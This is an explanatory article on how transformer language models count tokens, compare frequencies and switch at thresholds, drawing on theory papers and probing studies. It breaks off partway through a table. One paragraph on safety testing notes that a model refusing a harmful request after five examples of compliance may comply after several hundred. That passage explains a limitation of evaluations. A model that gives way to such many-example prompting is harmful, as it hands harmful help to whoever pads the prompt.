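# How transformers count, apply thresholds and respond to length

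## What does it mean for a transformer to count?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. Many of the things they do depend on quantity, such as closing the right number of brackets, breaking lines at a fixed width, or telling which of two words is more common in a passage. An ordinary program would handle such tasks with a variable that goes up by one each time a given symbol occurs. A transformer has no such variable, and it combines information from different places in a text mainly by averaging.

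### One string through the network

A tokenizer first cuts a string such as *aaab* into tokens, the units that the model processes, and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. We assume here that each letter is its own token, but real tokenizers often merge runs of the same character, so experiments with repeated characters need care. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The string is now four vectors, and the first three are identical unless the model also adds information about position.

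Each of these vectors is the initial value of the residual stream at its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers add. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

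A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $i$ it computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_w/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

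where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a score for how well position $j$ matches what position $i$ looks for. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output $o_i$ is therefore a weighted average of the values. The sums stop at $i$ because attention in these models is causal: a position receives information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. In *aaab*, only the final *b* has access to the whole string. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and adds all their outputs to the residual stream.

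The MLP then works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $h$ is the residual stream at that position and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP can turn a smooth quantity into a sharp step, but it has no access to other positions, so attention must gather the evidence for a count before the MLP can use it.

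After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

A transformer's layers do not loop over the string. To keep a running count, each token would have to add one to its predecessor's count, but it cannot read a count that its predecessor is still computing in the same layer. Each addition would therefore need another layer, as Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, and the number of layers is fixed while the text can grow. A transformer that counts long inputs in a single pass must use another method.

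### What averaging keeps and what it loses

Suppose a head gives every position the same score, and the value is 1 for an *a* and 0 for a *b*. The head's output is 3/4 at the end of *aaab* and 6/8, which is also 3/4, at the end of *aaabaaab*. The head computes the fraction of *a*'s, and their number can't be recovered from its output alone.

Uneven attention does not bring the number back. Let each *a* receive weight in proportion to $A$ and each *b* in proportion to $B$. With $n_a$ and $n_b$ occurrences, the total weight on the *a*'s is

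$$\frac{n_a A}{n_a A + n_b B},$$

and if both counts double, the twos cancel. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, extend this argument to every layer of a network. They prove that a transformer without causal masking and without positional encodings (the extra signals that mark where each token stands) assigns the same representations to the strings 10 and 1100. Such a network cannot count, whatever its weights.

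Real language models have causal masking, which lets a second layer tell the two strings apart. Suppose a second head, one layer up, averages the fractions that the first head computed at each position. For *aaab* those fractions are 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, with a mean of about 0.94. For *aaabaaab* the mean is about 0.87. But the second layer also separates strings that it should treat alike. *baaa* has the same length as *aaab* and the same three *a*'s, yet its mean is about 0.48, because the mean depends on order as well as number. Barbero and colleagues argue that this makes counting hard to learn from data, since the number of possible orderings grows so quickly with length.

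A cleaner remedy is to add a boundary token, such as a start-of-text marker, that occurs exactly once. With a marker of value 0 in front of both strings, equal attention now yields 3/5 for the short string and 6/9 for the long one. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) builds its theoretical counting transformers this way, so that at position $i$ the network holds the count divided by $i+1$. The count is still divided, but it can be measured in units of the marker's share of the attention, which is 1/5 in the short string and 1/9 in the long one.

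The start of a text is also the usual place for an attention sink, a token that receives much attention regardless of its meaning and whether or not the model is counting. The same token can be both a boundary marker and a sink, but it is useful for counting because it occurs once.

### Five problems under one name

"Counting" can refer to at least five different problems, which require different things of a network. The two strings above are enough to tell them apart.

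| Problem | Example | *aaab* | *aaabaaab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an exact count | How many *a*'s are there? | 3 | 6 |
| Comparing two frequencies | Are there more *a*'s than *b*'s? | yes | yes |
| Testing a fixed threshold | Are there at least four *a*'s? | no | yes |
| Counting modulo a number | Is the number of *a*'s odd? | yes | no |
| Responding to total length | How many tokens are there? | 4 | 8 |

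Comparison is the only row with the same answer in both columns. It is also the only problem here that can be solved by taking a plain average, because there are more *a*'s than *b*'s exactly when the fraction of *a*'s exceeds one half. Theorists call this task MAJORITY.

Testing for a fixed count, such as "at least four", is harder than testing for a fixed proportion. Four tokens are half of a string of eight but only 0.004 of a string of a thousand, so no single cut-off on the average works for every length. The model needs either the count itself or a value that varies with length to compare the average with.

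The modulo-two case, PARITY, is even harder. Adding one *a* always flips the answer, no matter how long the string is, but its effect on the average is roughly inversely proportional to the length. An approximate count is often good enough for a threshold but can't be used to compute PARITY.

Length differs from the count of a particular token because it includes every token. In a mixed string, the number of *a*'s and the number of tokens can vary independently, but in a string of only *a*'s they are equal. If an experimenter repeats one token and the output changes, that alone does not show whether the change depends on the token's count, its share of the text or the length of the input. A change after the hundredth repetition also does not show that the model has counted to a hundred.

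### Looking inside

Researchers can rarely tell from outputs alone which quantity a model has computed, so they examine its activations, the numbers the network produces internally as it runs. Three methods recur in studies of counting.

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to read a quantity from the activations. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line of text. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The probe fits well even though the model represents the count along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, not along a straight line.

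A probe can also succeed on information that the network never uses. In an example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a tiny network receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three hidden units that hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. Its output is the value of the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ without error, but that unit has an output weight of zero, so changing it would not affect the output. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses. Probes for counts have a further problem. Longer texts contain more of almost everything, so a probe trained to predict the number of commas may in fact be detecting length.

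A causal intervention tests whether a model uses an internal activation by changing or removing it and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from a run of the same model on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method in detail. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar method, replacing the part of the activations that encodes the character count with its average value for a different count. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. This is much better evidence that the model uses the count to predict line breaks than the probe provides.

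Evidence from interventions is still not a full explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the main ways interventions mislead: the patch may carry variables correlated with the intended variable, it may put the network into a state that no real input produces, and the explanation may hold only for a narrow set of prompts. Several circuits may also implement the same behaviour, so removing one can leave the output intact even though that circuit normally contributes.

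The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer, which gives a ranking of vocabulary tokens as if the model had to stop there. For a question whose answer is "3", one can look for the first layer at which the token "3" ranks highest. This shows when the answer takes a form close to the output, but it can miss everything before that. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. A count represented as a position on a twisting curve is probably such information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens also fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly available language models, and that even where it seems to work, different layers may represent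 the same feature differently.

### What a network can express, learn and carry over

Theories of counting are hard to test on natural text because the right answer is often debatable and many cues point to it at once. Theorists prefer formal languages, which are precisely defined sets of strings, and ask whether a network can tell the strings in the set from all others. MAJORITY and PARITY both define such sets, as does Dyck-1, the set of correctly balanced strings of one kind of bracket. The string `(())()` belongs to Dyck-1. The string `())(` has two brackets of each type but does not belong, because after the third symbol more brackets have closed than opened. A network that recognizes Dyck-1 must therefore compare the two counts at every position, including the end. Experimenters know the right answer for every string in tasks like these and can generate strings of any length, and theorists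 can sometimes prove what a network can or cannot do.

The proofs depend heavily on their idealized assumptions. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that transformers with infinite numerical precision are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a computer can. Barbero and colleagues assume finite precision and find counting problems that a transformer cannot solve. These results are compatible because their assumptions differ, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) traces many apparent conflicts in the field to such differences.

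Even with the assumptions fixed, "transformers can count" may mean three things.

Expressivity concerns whether suitable weights exist. A researcher can prove that they do by writing them down, without training a model. Shaffy and colleagues say their bounds show "which parameters exist, not that training finds them".

Learnability concerns whether training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit examples, arrives at weights that perform the task. Trained networks sometimes share features with those constructed in theory. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) constructs a network that uses a start-of-sequence token to extract counts, and finds that the token also plays a special role in trained networks.

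Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, formalize it by fitting a network to a task on inputs up to length $n/2$ and asking whether it is still correct up to length $n$. Success on short inputs does not guarantee success on longer ones. They note, for example, that transformers that have learned to copy short strings often fail on longer strings with repeated substrings, even though the architecture can easily express copying of long strings.

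*Contextual Counting* (2024) describes a related failure whose cause is visible inside the network. The task was to count the 1s within bracketed regions of a sequence. One model, which had no start-of-sequence token, learned to use the closing brackets as its reference instead. This worked while the number of regions stayed the same, but the counts were wrong when it changed, because the number of closing brackets changed too. Results on the training data would not have distinguished this network from one with a sound method.

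Safety testing has the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines behavioural analysis as the study of inputs and outputs over a finite test set, which must have a longest prompt. Some changes in a language model's behaviour appear only after a token has repeated many times, or after the prompt has given many examples of the new behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request after five examples of compliance may comply after several hundred, and a test that stops at five examples will miss this change.

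## How can attention turn an average into a count?

Take an attention head that gives weight only to the $n$ copies of a target token and to one boundary token, which serves as the fixed reference. Each target has the attention score $c_t$, and the boundary token has the score $c_b$. After softmax, the targets together receive the share

$$\lambda_n = \frac{n\,e^{c_t}}{n\,e^{c_t} + e^{c_b}} = \frac{n}{n+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = e^{c_b - c_t}.$$

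Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the boundary token relative to one target. If the head's value is 1 at a target and 0 at the boundary token, its output is $\lambda_n$. Solving for $n$ gives $n = \gamma\lambda_n/(1-\lambda_n)$, so any later part of the network that can compute this function can recover the count.

With $\gamma = 1$, the boundary token weighs as much as one target:

| Count $n$ | Share $n/(n+1)$ | Gap to the next count |
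|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500000 | 0.166667 |
| 2 | 0.666667 | 0.083333 |
| 10 | 0.909091 | 0.007576 |
| 100 | 0.990099 | 0.000097 |
| 101 | 0.990196 | 0.000095 |

In general, the gap between the outputs for $n$ and $n+1$ is $\gamma/\big((n+\gamma)(n+1+\gamma)\big)$, which shrinks roughly as $\gamma/n^2$ once $n$ is much larger than $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the step from 1 to 2 changes the output about 1,700 times as much as the step from 100 to 101. A very large $\gamma$ makes the steps more even, but it also makes them all small. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the step from 1 to 2 is 0.000100 and the step from 100 to 101 is 0.000098.

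*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) builds this method into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program finds the length of a text by attending equally to every position, averaging a value that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, and taking the reciprocal of the result. In a text of eight tokens, the average is 1/8 and the reciprocal is 8. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts any chosen set of positions. If each letter of *hello* selects every position that holds the same letter, including its own, it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

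Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It translates `selector_width` into one attention layer followed by one MLP, and requires a start-of-sequence token. Ordinary transformer parts are therefore enough for counting. But the compiled models lack layer normalization, a standard component of language models that might interfere with a count by rescaling vectors.

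### What softmax costs

The shrinking gaps come from dividing by the total weight, and a head that skips the division can count by adding up the weights. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), the task is to count how many cells in a small coloured grid share each cell's colour. A model without softmax learned to give a weight of about 0.23 to every cell of the same colour and almost none to the rest, so the weights add up to about 0.23 times the count. This model scored 100% in every test, while a standard transformer failed.

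Shaffy and colleagues calculate how much softmax hinders counting in about the smallest model that can count. The model must count the spaces in a sequence of up to $L$ spaces and letters, followed by a boundary symbol. It has one attention head, no MLP and no information about position. It reads out the count by regression, taking the dot product of the head's output with a single vector $w$ and rounding to the nearest whole number.

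One way to measure what a transformer needs is to find the smallest limit on the norm, or magnitude, of every learned vector that still allows correct answers on all inputs up to length $L$. Norms are limited in practice because training methods often restrict them and low-precision number formats handle large values badly.

Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights, without softmax. Every space then adds the same vector to the output, so the outputs for successive counts are evenly spaced along a ray. One fixed $w$ can therefore recover the count at any length $L$, and the norms need not grow with $L$.

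Softmax attention produces a weighted average of the embeddings. In a text of $n$ spaces and no letters, the output lies a fraction $n/(n+\gamma)$ of the way from the boundary token's embedding to the space's embedding. Each additional space therefore moves the output a shorter distance than the last. A linear read-out converts equal distances into equal changes in the predicted count, so no finite weights can make the prediction exact.

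Rounding solves the problem if $\gamma$ is large enough to keep every count near the start of the segment, where the gaps between counts are almost equal. Shaffy and colleagues construct a model that predicts $\gamma n/(n+m+\gamma)$ for a text with $n$ spaces and $m$ letters. For texts of up to $L$ characters, the error is at most $L^2/(L+\gamma)$, which is below 1/2 when $\gamma = 2L^2$. For $L = 100$, this gives $\gamma = 20{,}000$. A text of 100 spaces lies 0.5% of the way along the segment, and the prediction is 99.502, barely above the 99.5 needed to round to 100.

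The read-out has to multiply these small displacements by $\gamma$, which is about $L^2$. This factor is the dot product of $w$ and the space's embedding, so if the two vectors share it equally, each needs a norm of order $L$ (141 in the example). A large $\gamma$ needs only a modest difference between two scores, because it depends exponentially on them, and a difference of 9.9 gives 20,000. The paper also proves that no other choice of weights in this model lets the norms grow more slowly than in proportion to $L$.

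### From a segment to an arc

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the vector to a fixed norm. Pre-normalization applies it before attention, and post-normalization applies it after. Most models then multiply each entry by a learned gain, which "bare" normalization omits.

Post-normalization discards the norm of the head's output, so one might expect it to destroy the count. The count survives in the direction. Up to a common factor, the output is $A + nC$, where $A$ comes from the boundary token and $C$ from a single space. Suppose that $A$ and $C$ are perpendicular, as in the construction by Shaffy and colleagues. As $n$ grows, the direction turns from $A$ towards $C$, and the normalized vector moves along an arc. Its angle is $\arctan(\omega n)$, where $\omega$ is the norm of $C$ divided by the norm of $A$. A linear read-out of the arc gives the prediction

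$$\hat{y} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2 n^2}}.$$

The error stays below 1/2 if $\omega = L^{-3/2}$. For $L = 100$, $\omega$ is 1/1,000, and the prediction for a text of 100 spaces is 99.504. This is almost the same as the prediction on the segment, but the read-out multiplies by only 1,000 instead of 20,000.

The arc needs less stretching because it stays nearly straight for longer. In both cases the model starts from evenly spaced points and divides them by a quantity that grows with the count. How much this divisor grows depends on the ratio of the spaces' contribution to the boundary token's. Softmax adds the ratio to the divisor, so a ratio of 0.1 enlarges the divisor by 10%. For the arc, the divisor is the norm of $A + nC$, which depends on the square of the ratio, so the same ratio enlarges it by only 0.5%.

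The required norms also depend on how many vectors share the growth. Without normalization, $w$ and the space's embedding share a factor of about $L^2$, so each grows as $L$. Bare post-normalization fixes the norm of everything that reaches the read-out, so larger embeddings no longer help and $w$ must supply the whole factor of $L^{3/2}$. A learned gain, applied after the normalization, multiplies $w$, so the two can share this factor and each grows only as $L^{3/4}$.

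Bare pre-normalization instead limits $\gamma$. It gives every embedding the norm $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, before attention computes the scores. The scores then lie between $-\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d}$, so $\gamma$ is at most $e^{2\sqrt{d}}$. Counting to $L$ needs a $\gamma$ of order $L^2$, so the maximum length is of order $e^{\sqrt{d}}$. A larger $w$ does not help, because it widens the gaps without making them equal. For $d = 16$, the bounds in the proof put the maximum length between 27 and 110. For the several thousand dimensions of a large language model, it would exceed the length of any text. Either a learned gain or learned query and key matrices would remove this limit.

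| Attention | Normalization | Where the counts lie | Norm needed to count to $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | evenly spaced on a ray | constant |
| Softmax | none | segment | $L$ |
| Softmax | post, bare | arc | $L^{3/2}$ |
| Softmax | post, learned gain | arc, before the gain | $L^{3/4}$ |
| Softmax | pre, bare | segment | none suffices beyond the cap |
| Softmax | pre, learned gain | segment | $L$ |

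A classification read-out avoids the growing norms. It has one vector and one bias for each possible count and picks the count with the highest score. The counts no longer need to be evenly spaced, because crowded points on a segment or an arc are still in the right order. Shaffy and colleagues prove that bounded norms are enough at every length and for every placement of normalization, including bare pre-normalization.

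A classifier needs about $L$ times as much storage as regression at the same precision, and its margins are very small. In one such classifier, the correct count's score exceeds a rival's by the square of the difference between their shares. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct count of 100 outscores 101 by less than 0.00000001. A language model that answers with a number also uses a classifier, since its output matrix has one vector per token.

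Training produced solutions much like these. In a post-normalized model that counted up to 1,000, the regression version placed all 1,001 counts within an arc of 0.0002 radians, while the classifier spread them over 1.7 radians. The classifier's smallest winning margin fell from about $10^{-3}$ at $L = 100$ to $10^{-6}$ at $L = 1{,}000$. At the longer length, only one of three runs got every input right.

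When every norm was capped, the reachable length grew at the predicted rate both without normalization and with bare post-normalization. With a learned gain, it grew more slowly than predicted, but at a cap of 1,000 the model still counted to 10,000, compared with 1,000 without normalization. These experiments used L-BFGS, an optimizer suited to small problems. With Adam, which is closer to how language models are trained, six models without normalization gave the right count on about 99% of unseen inputs at $L = 250$ after 20 million updates, but only one was right on every input. The models' norms reached the required scale early, but $\gamma$ lagged behind.

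The theory covers a single head in a single layer, with fixed query and key matrices and no MLP. It does not establish how a deep network counts, because an MLP can perform the inversion that a linear read-out cannot. Shaffy and colleagues only hypothesize that limited norms contribute to failures beyond the training length.

Their measurements on Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba, also show how hard it is to apply the theory to a trained language model. They asked the model to count a letter in lists of 256 items. At the last layer, the representations of neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were 0.45 times as far apart as those between 1 and 10. The formula $n/(n+\gamma)$ also crowds larger counts together, but it does not predict the crowding here, because all the lists had the same length. At a fixed length, the simple model spaces the counts evenly if targets and distractors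 have equal scores.

### Counting whichever token the prompt names

The model above counts only spaces, but a language model may have to count any of tens of thousands of tokens. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study this problem as Query Count, the task of returning the number of times the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence. For *aabbaccda*, the answer is 4. They give two constructions, each with one layer and one head.

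The Histogram construction gives each of the $m$ tokens in the vocabulary its own axis in the embedding space. Attending equally to all positions averages the embeddings, so each coordinate is proportional to its token's count. For *aabbaccda*, the coordinates are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1, and an MLP selects the one for the queried token. Softmax attention divides each count by the length, 9, so the model also needs the length or a boundary token to recover the counts.

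Giving each distinct token its own axis requires at least as many dimensions as distinct tokens, $d \ge m$. With fewer dimensions, some embeddings overlap, and copies of one token change the count of another. Among 128 embeddings of unit norm in 64 dimensions, at least one pair has a dot product of 0.089 or more in absolute value. Two hundred copies of one token in that pair would shift the count of the other by at least about 18.

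In the CountAttend construction, the query at the last position has high scores only with copies of the same token, so each of the $c$ copies receives a weight of about $1/c$. A positional signal marks the last position, which lets the head output that position's weight alone. This is the boundary-token method with $\gamma = 1$. In *aabbaccda*, the final *a* is the reference and receives 1/4 of the weight, while the other three *a*'s receive 3/4. An MLP then inverts 1/4 to get 4.

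CountAttend works with far fewer dimensions than tokens, since $d$ only has to exceed about $\log m$, but its inversion step needs many neurons. The usual MLP computes a curve made of straight pieces, and each neuron adds one bend. Approximating $1/x$ closely enough to separate all counts up to the context length $n$ takes a number of bends, and so of neurons, proportional to $n$. The attention scores must also grow with $\log n$, or the many non-matching tokens would together receive too much weight.

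A network can therefore count exactly by using either embedding dimensions that grow in proportion to the vocabulary or MLP neurons that grow in proportion to the context length. Large language models have many more tokens in their vocabulary than embedding dimensions, so they cannot keep a full histogram by giving each token its own axis.

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Errors rose steadily with vocabulary size, though more slowly in models with more dimensions, and eventually matched those from guessing the average count. Extra layers and heads delayed this rise but did not prevent it.

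They describe $d = m$ as a sharp threshold, but the proofs establish it only for the Histogram construction. Their lower bound for deeper networks depends on the vocabulary through $m^{1/d}$, which is only 1.10 for 512 tokens and 64 dimensions. The bound is more informative about context length, because it shows that a network that counts over longer contexts must be more sensitive to its input and so needs larger weights. Training lasted only 3,000 steps, so part of the error may reflect slow learning.

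The limit is firmer for reporting how often the most frequent token occurs. A one-layer transformer can do this only if $d \times h \times p$ grows in proportion to the vocabulary size or the context length, whichever is smaller. Here $h$ is the number of heads and $p$ the number of bits per number. All information about the earlier text reaches the last position through the outputs of the heads. If those outputs hold too few bits, the network cannot even determine whether any token occurs twice, however large its weights or its MLP.

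### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová studied which strategies small networks learn for counting. For each token, the network must output the number of times that token appears in the sequence, so the correct output for *ABDDBB* is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments used one-layer networks and sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32.

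In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens with one another, as in CountAttend. The explicit construction sets the embedding of the start-of-sequence token to the sum of all the other embeddings. Every token then has a score of 1 with the start token, 1 with its own copies and 0 with everything else. For a token that occurs $k$ times, the weight on the start token after softmax is

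$$\frac{e}{(k+1)\,e + (10-k)},$$

where $e$ is Euler's number. This gives 0.188 for one occurrence, 0.152 for three and 0.128 for five. A single hidden neuron in the MLP is enough to pass this value on.

CountAttend, by contrast, needs an MLP whose width grows with the context length, because the MLP must output the count itself. The networks in *Counting in Small Transformers* instead end in a classifier with one score per count, which needs only the order of the values. The single-head model of Shaffy and colleagues involves the same trade-off between regression and classification.

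In inventory-based counting, attention can simply average the token embeddings, and the MLP has one hidden neuron for each token in the alphabet. The residual stream also contains the current token's own embedding, which adds 1 to the matching neuron's input, and a bias of −1 cancels it. If the current token appears $k$ times, the matching neuron's input is then $k/10$. Every other neuron's input is zero or below, so it outputs zero. All the sequences have ten tokens, so a given fraction always corresponds to the same count. The method needs at least 32 hidden neurons but no boundary token.

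The trained networks largely divided along these lines. With softmax and a start token, a network with only two hidden neurons and 45 dimensions reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention weight on the start token varied with the count. When Behrens and colleagues fed the MLP artificial mixtures with different amounts of the start token's embedding, the predicted count changed with the amount. This is direct evidence that the MLP computes the count from the start token's share of the mixture.

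Softmax networks without a start token approached 100% accuracy only when the embedding dimension and the number of hidden neurons were both large enough for an inventory. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a signal shared by all tokens has the same value after averaging, whatever the count. In these networks, the MLP's prediction depended mainly on how much of the current token's embedding was in the mixture.

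The learned weights did not match the constructions exactly. When a network was large enough for both strategies, the analysis could not show which one it used or whether it combined them. Some networks also counted almost perfectly with fewer than 32 dimensions, which is further reason to doubt that $d = m$ is a hard limit, at least for short sequences. Small errors from overlapping embeddings often don't change the answer, because it is a whole number, and softmax can reduce the weight on tokens that overlap only partly. Longer sequences leave less margin for these errors, and networks with the same training budget did worse on sequences of 30 tokens.

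### Counting features in GPT-2 small

Small networks trained only on counting may learn methods that a language model never develops. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for simple rules inside GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model trained on web text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head to decompose it into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They described each feature by the words that raise or lower its activation. Under a counting rule, a feature becomes active when a word has occurred more than a certain number of times, or more often than some other word.

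One feature of a head in the first layer appears to follow such a rule. It tends to be more active when the word *games* has appeared several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of this kind and did not test the rule by changing the number of occurrences. The example also does not show whether the feature responds to the word's count or to its share of the text.

Friedman and colleagues' experiment on distractors gives better causal evidence that first-layer heads respond to quantity. One feature, for example, is active at the end of web addresses, where *com* follows *://*. The word *twitter* is a distractor for this feature because it draws attention away from the *://* and weakens the activation. The researchers took texts that activated various first-layer features and inserted one to four copies of a distractor at the beginning. On average, the activation fell further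 as they added more copies. This is expected with softmax, because every copy adds weight to the denominator.

When one word raises a feature and another lowers it, the result depends on their relative frequency, so the network can compare how often the two words occur without recovering either count. Such comparisons are a basic operation in C-RASP, a small programming language that theorists use to describe what transformers can compute.

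## How do transformers compare frequencies and switch at a threshold?

One attention head is enough for MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s. The head gives every *a* the value +1 and every *b* the value −1, and attends equally to all positions. For a string with $n_a$ *a*'s, $n_b$ *b*'s and length $n$, its output is

$$m = \frac{n_a - n_b}{n}.$$

The answer is yes exactly when $m$ is positive, so the MLP only has to test the sign of $m$. Dividing by the length changes the size of $m$ but not its sign, so MAJORITY needs no boundary token.

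The size of $m$ still affects the MLP. With six *a*'s and five *b*'s, $m$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. With 501 *a*'s and 500 *b*'s, the lead is again one token, but $m$ is only about 0.001. Leads this small are uncommon in random strings. If each of 1,001 letters is equally likely to be *a* or *b*, the average lead is about 25 tokens, and only about one string in twenty has a lead of one. A test on random strings therefore consists mostly of easy cases.

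### Turning a small margin into a switch

Two MLP units that replace negative numbers with zero, known as ReLU units, can form a ramp:

$$s(m) = \mathrm{ReLU}(km) - \mathrm{ReLU}(km - 1).$$

The ramp is 0 when $m$ is zero or less, rises linearly as $m$ goes from 0 to $1/k$, and stays at 1 after that. With $k = 100$, a one-token lead gives the full value of 1 at length 11 but only 0.1 at length 1,001. For MAJORITY, the ramp is therefore an exact switch up to length $k$ and a gradual one at longer lengths. Larger weights make the ramp steeper, but no finite weights make it exact at every length.

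Yang and Chiang get around this by making the ramp narrower as the text grows. The boundary token supplies the value $1/(i+1)$ at position $i$, which the MLP uses to set the ramp's width. Counts are whole numbers, so a comparison never falls on the slope. The result is $+0.5/(i+1)$ if the comparison is true and $-0.5/(i+1)$ if it is false. The MLP clips all other entries of the vector to the same two values, and layer normalization then scales everything to +1 or −1. The clipping destroys the counts, but the construction doesn't use them after the comparison.

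In practice, the switch still weakens with length even with layer normalization, because implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing by its square root, to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical constant of $10^{-5}$, entries of $\pm 0.5/1{,}001$ come out as about ±0.16 instead of ±1.

Rounding is another possible source of a sharp step. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, study transformers that round each head's output down to a multiple of a small fixed number. Zero stays zero, but even a tiny negative output is rounded down to the first multiple below zero. Zero and negative outputs therefore differ by at least that fixed number at every input length, which lets the MLP distinguish them.

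### At least five

A test for "at least five *a*'s" needs a reference of fixed size as well as the average, and a boundary token can provide it. Suppose each *a* has the value +1, every other letter 0 and the boundary token −4. Equal attention then gives

$$\frac{n_a - 4}{n+1},$$

which is positive exactly when there are at least five *a*'s. The threshold is stored in the value of the boundary token, and the MLP again tests only a sign. A positional signal that reveals the length could also serve as the reference.

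The margin still shrinks with length. In a text of 1,000 letters, five *a*'s give 1/1,001 and four give 0. A head that attends only to the *a*'s and the boundary token avoids this. If it weights them all equally, the *a*'s receive 4/5 of the attention when there are four and 5/6 when there are five. A cut-off at 0.817 separates the two cases, whatever the length of the text.

But softmax never gives the other letters a weight of exactly zero. Suppose each one's score is 10 below that of an *a*, so that its weight is $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, times that of an *a*. Five *a*'s among 1,000 other letters receive 0.827 of the attention, which is still above the cut-off. Among 10,000 other letters they receive only 0.775, and the network gives the output for fewer than five.

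*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) proposes multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ to counter this kind of dilution. If an irrelevant letter's score was 2 below that of an *a*, its weight relative to the *a* becomes $n^{-2}$, so $n$ such letters together have only $1/n$ of the *a*'s weight. Chiang and Cholak tested the change on deciding whether a string starts with a 1. Standard models trained on strings of length 10 did little better than chance at length 1,000, while models with scaled scores learned to answer perfectly.

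### A language for counting and comparing

Yang and Chiang's C-RASP describes computations built from such averages and sign tests. A program is a list of operations, each of which computes a value at every position $i$ from the text up to that point.

| Operation | Notation | Value at position $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol test | $Q_a(i)$ | true if position $i$ holds an *a* |
| Counting | $\#[j \le i]\,P(j)$ | the number of positions up to $i$ where $P$ is true |
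| Arithmetic | $C_1(i) + C_2(i)$, $C_1(i) - C_2(i)$, constants | a whole number |
| Comparison | $C_1(i) \le C_2(i)$ | true or false |
| Boolean | not, and | true or false |

The full language also has conditionals, minima and maxima, which are convenient but add no expressive power. A program accepts a string if its last operation is true at the last position.

MAJORITY takes one comparison of two counts, and "at least five *a*'s" compares a count with the constant 5. Dyck-1, the language of correctly balanced brackets, requires two things. The whole string must have as many closing brackets as opening ones, and no prefix may have more closing than opening brackets. A program for it is

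$$\begin{aligned}
O(i) &= \#[j \le i]\; Q_{\text{open}}(j)\\
K(i) &= \#[j \le i]\; Q_{\text{close}}(j)\\
V(i) &= O(i) < K(i)\\
N(i) &= \#[j \le i]\; V(j)\\
D(i) &= \big(O(i) = K(i)\big) \text{ and } \big(N(i) = 0\big)
\end{aligned}$$

$O$ and $K$ count opening and closing brackets. $V$ marks a violation, a position where more brackets have closed than opened, and $N$ counts the violations so far. On the balanced string `(())()`, the program computes:

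| | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O$, opening | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
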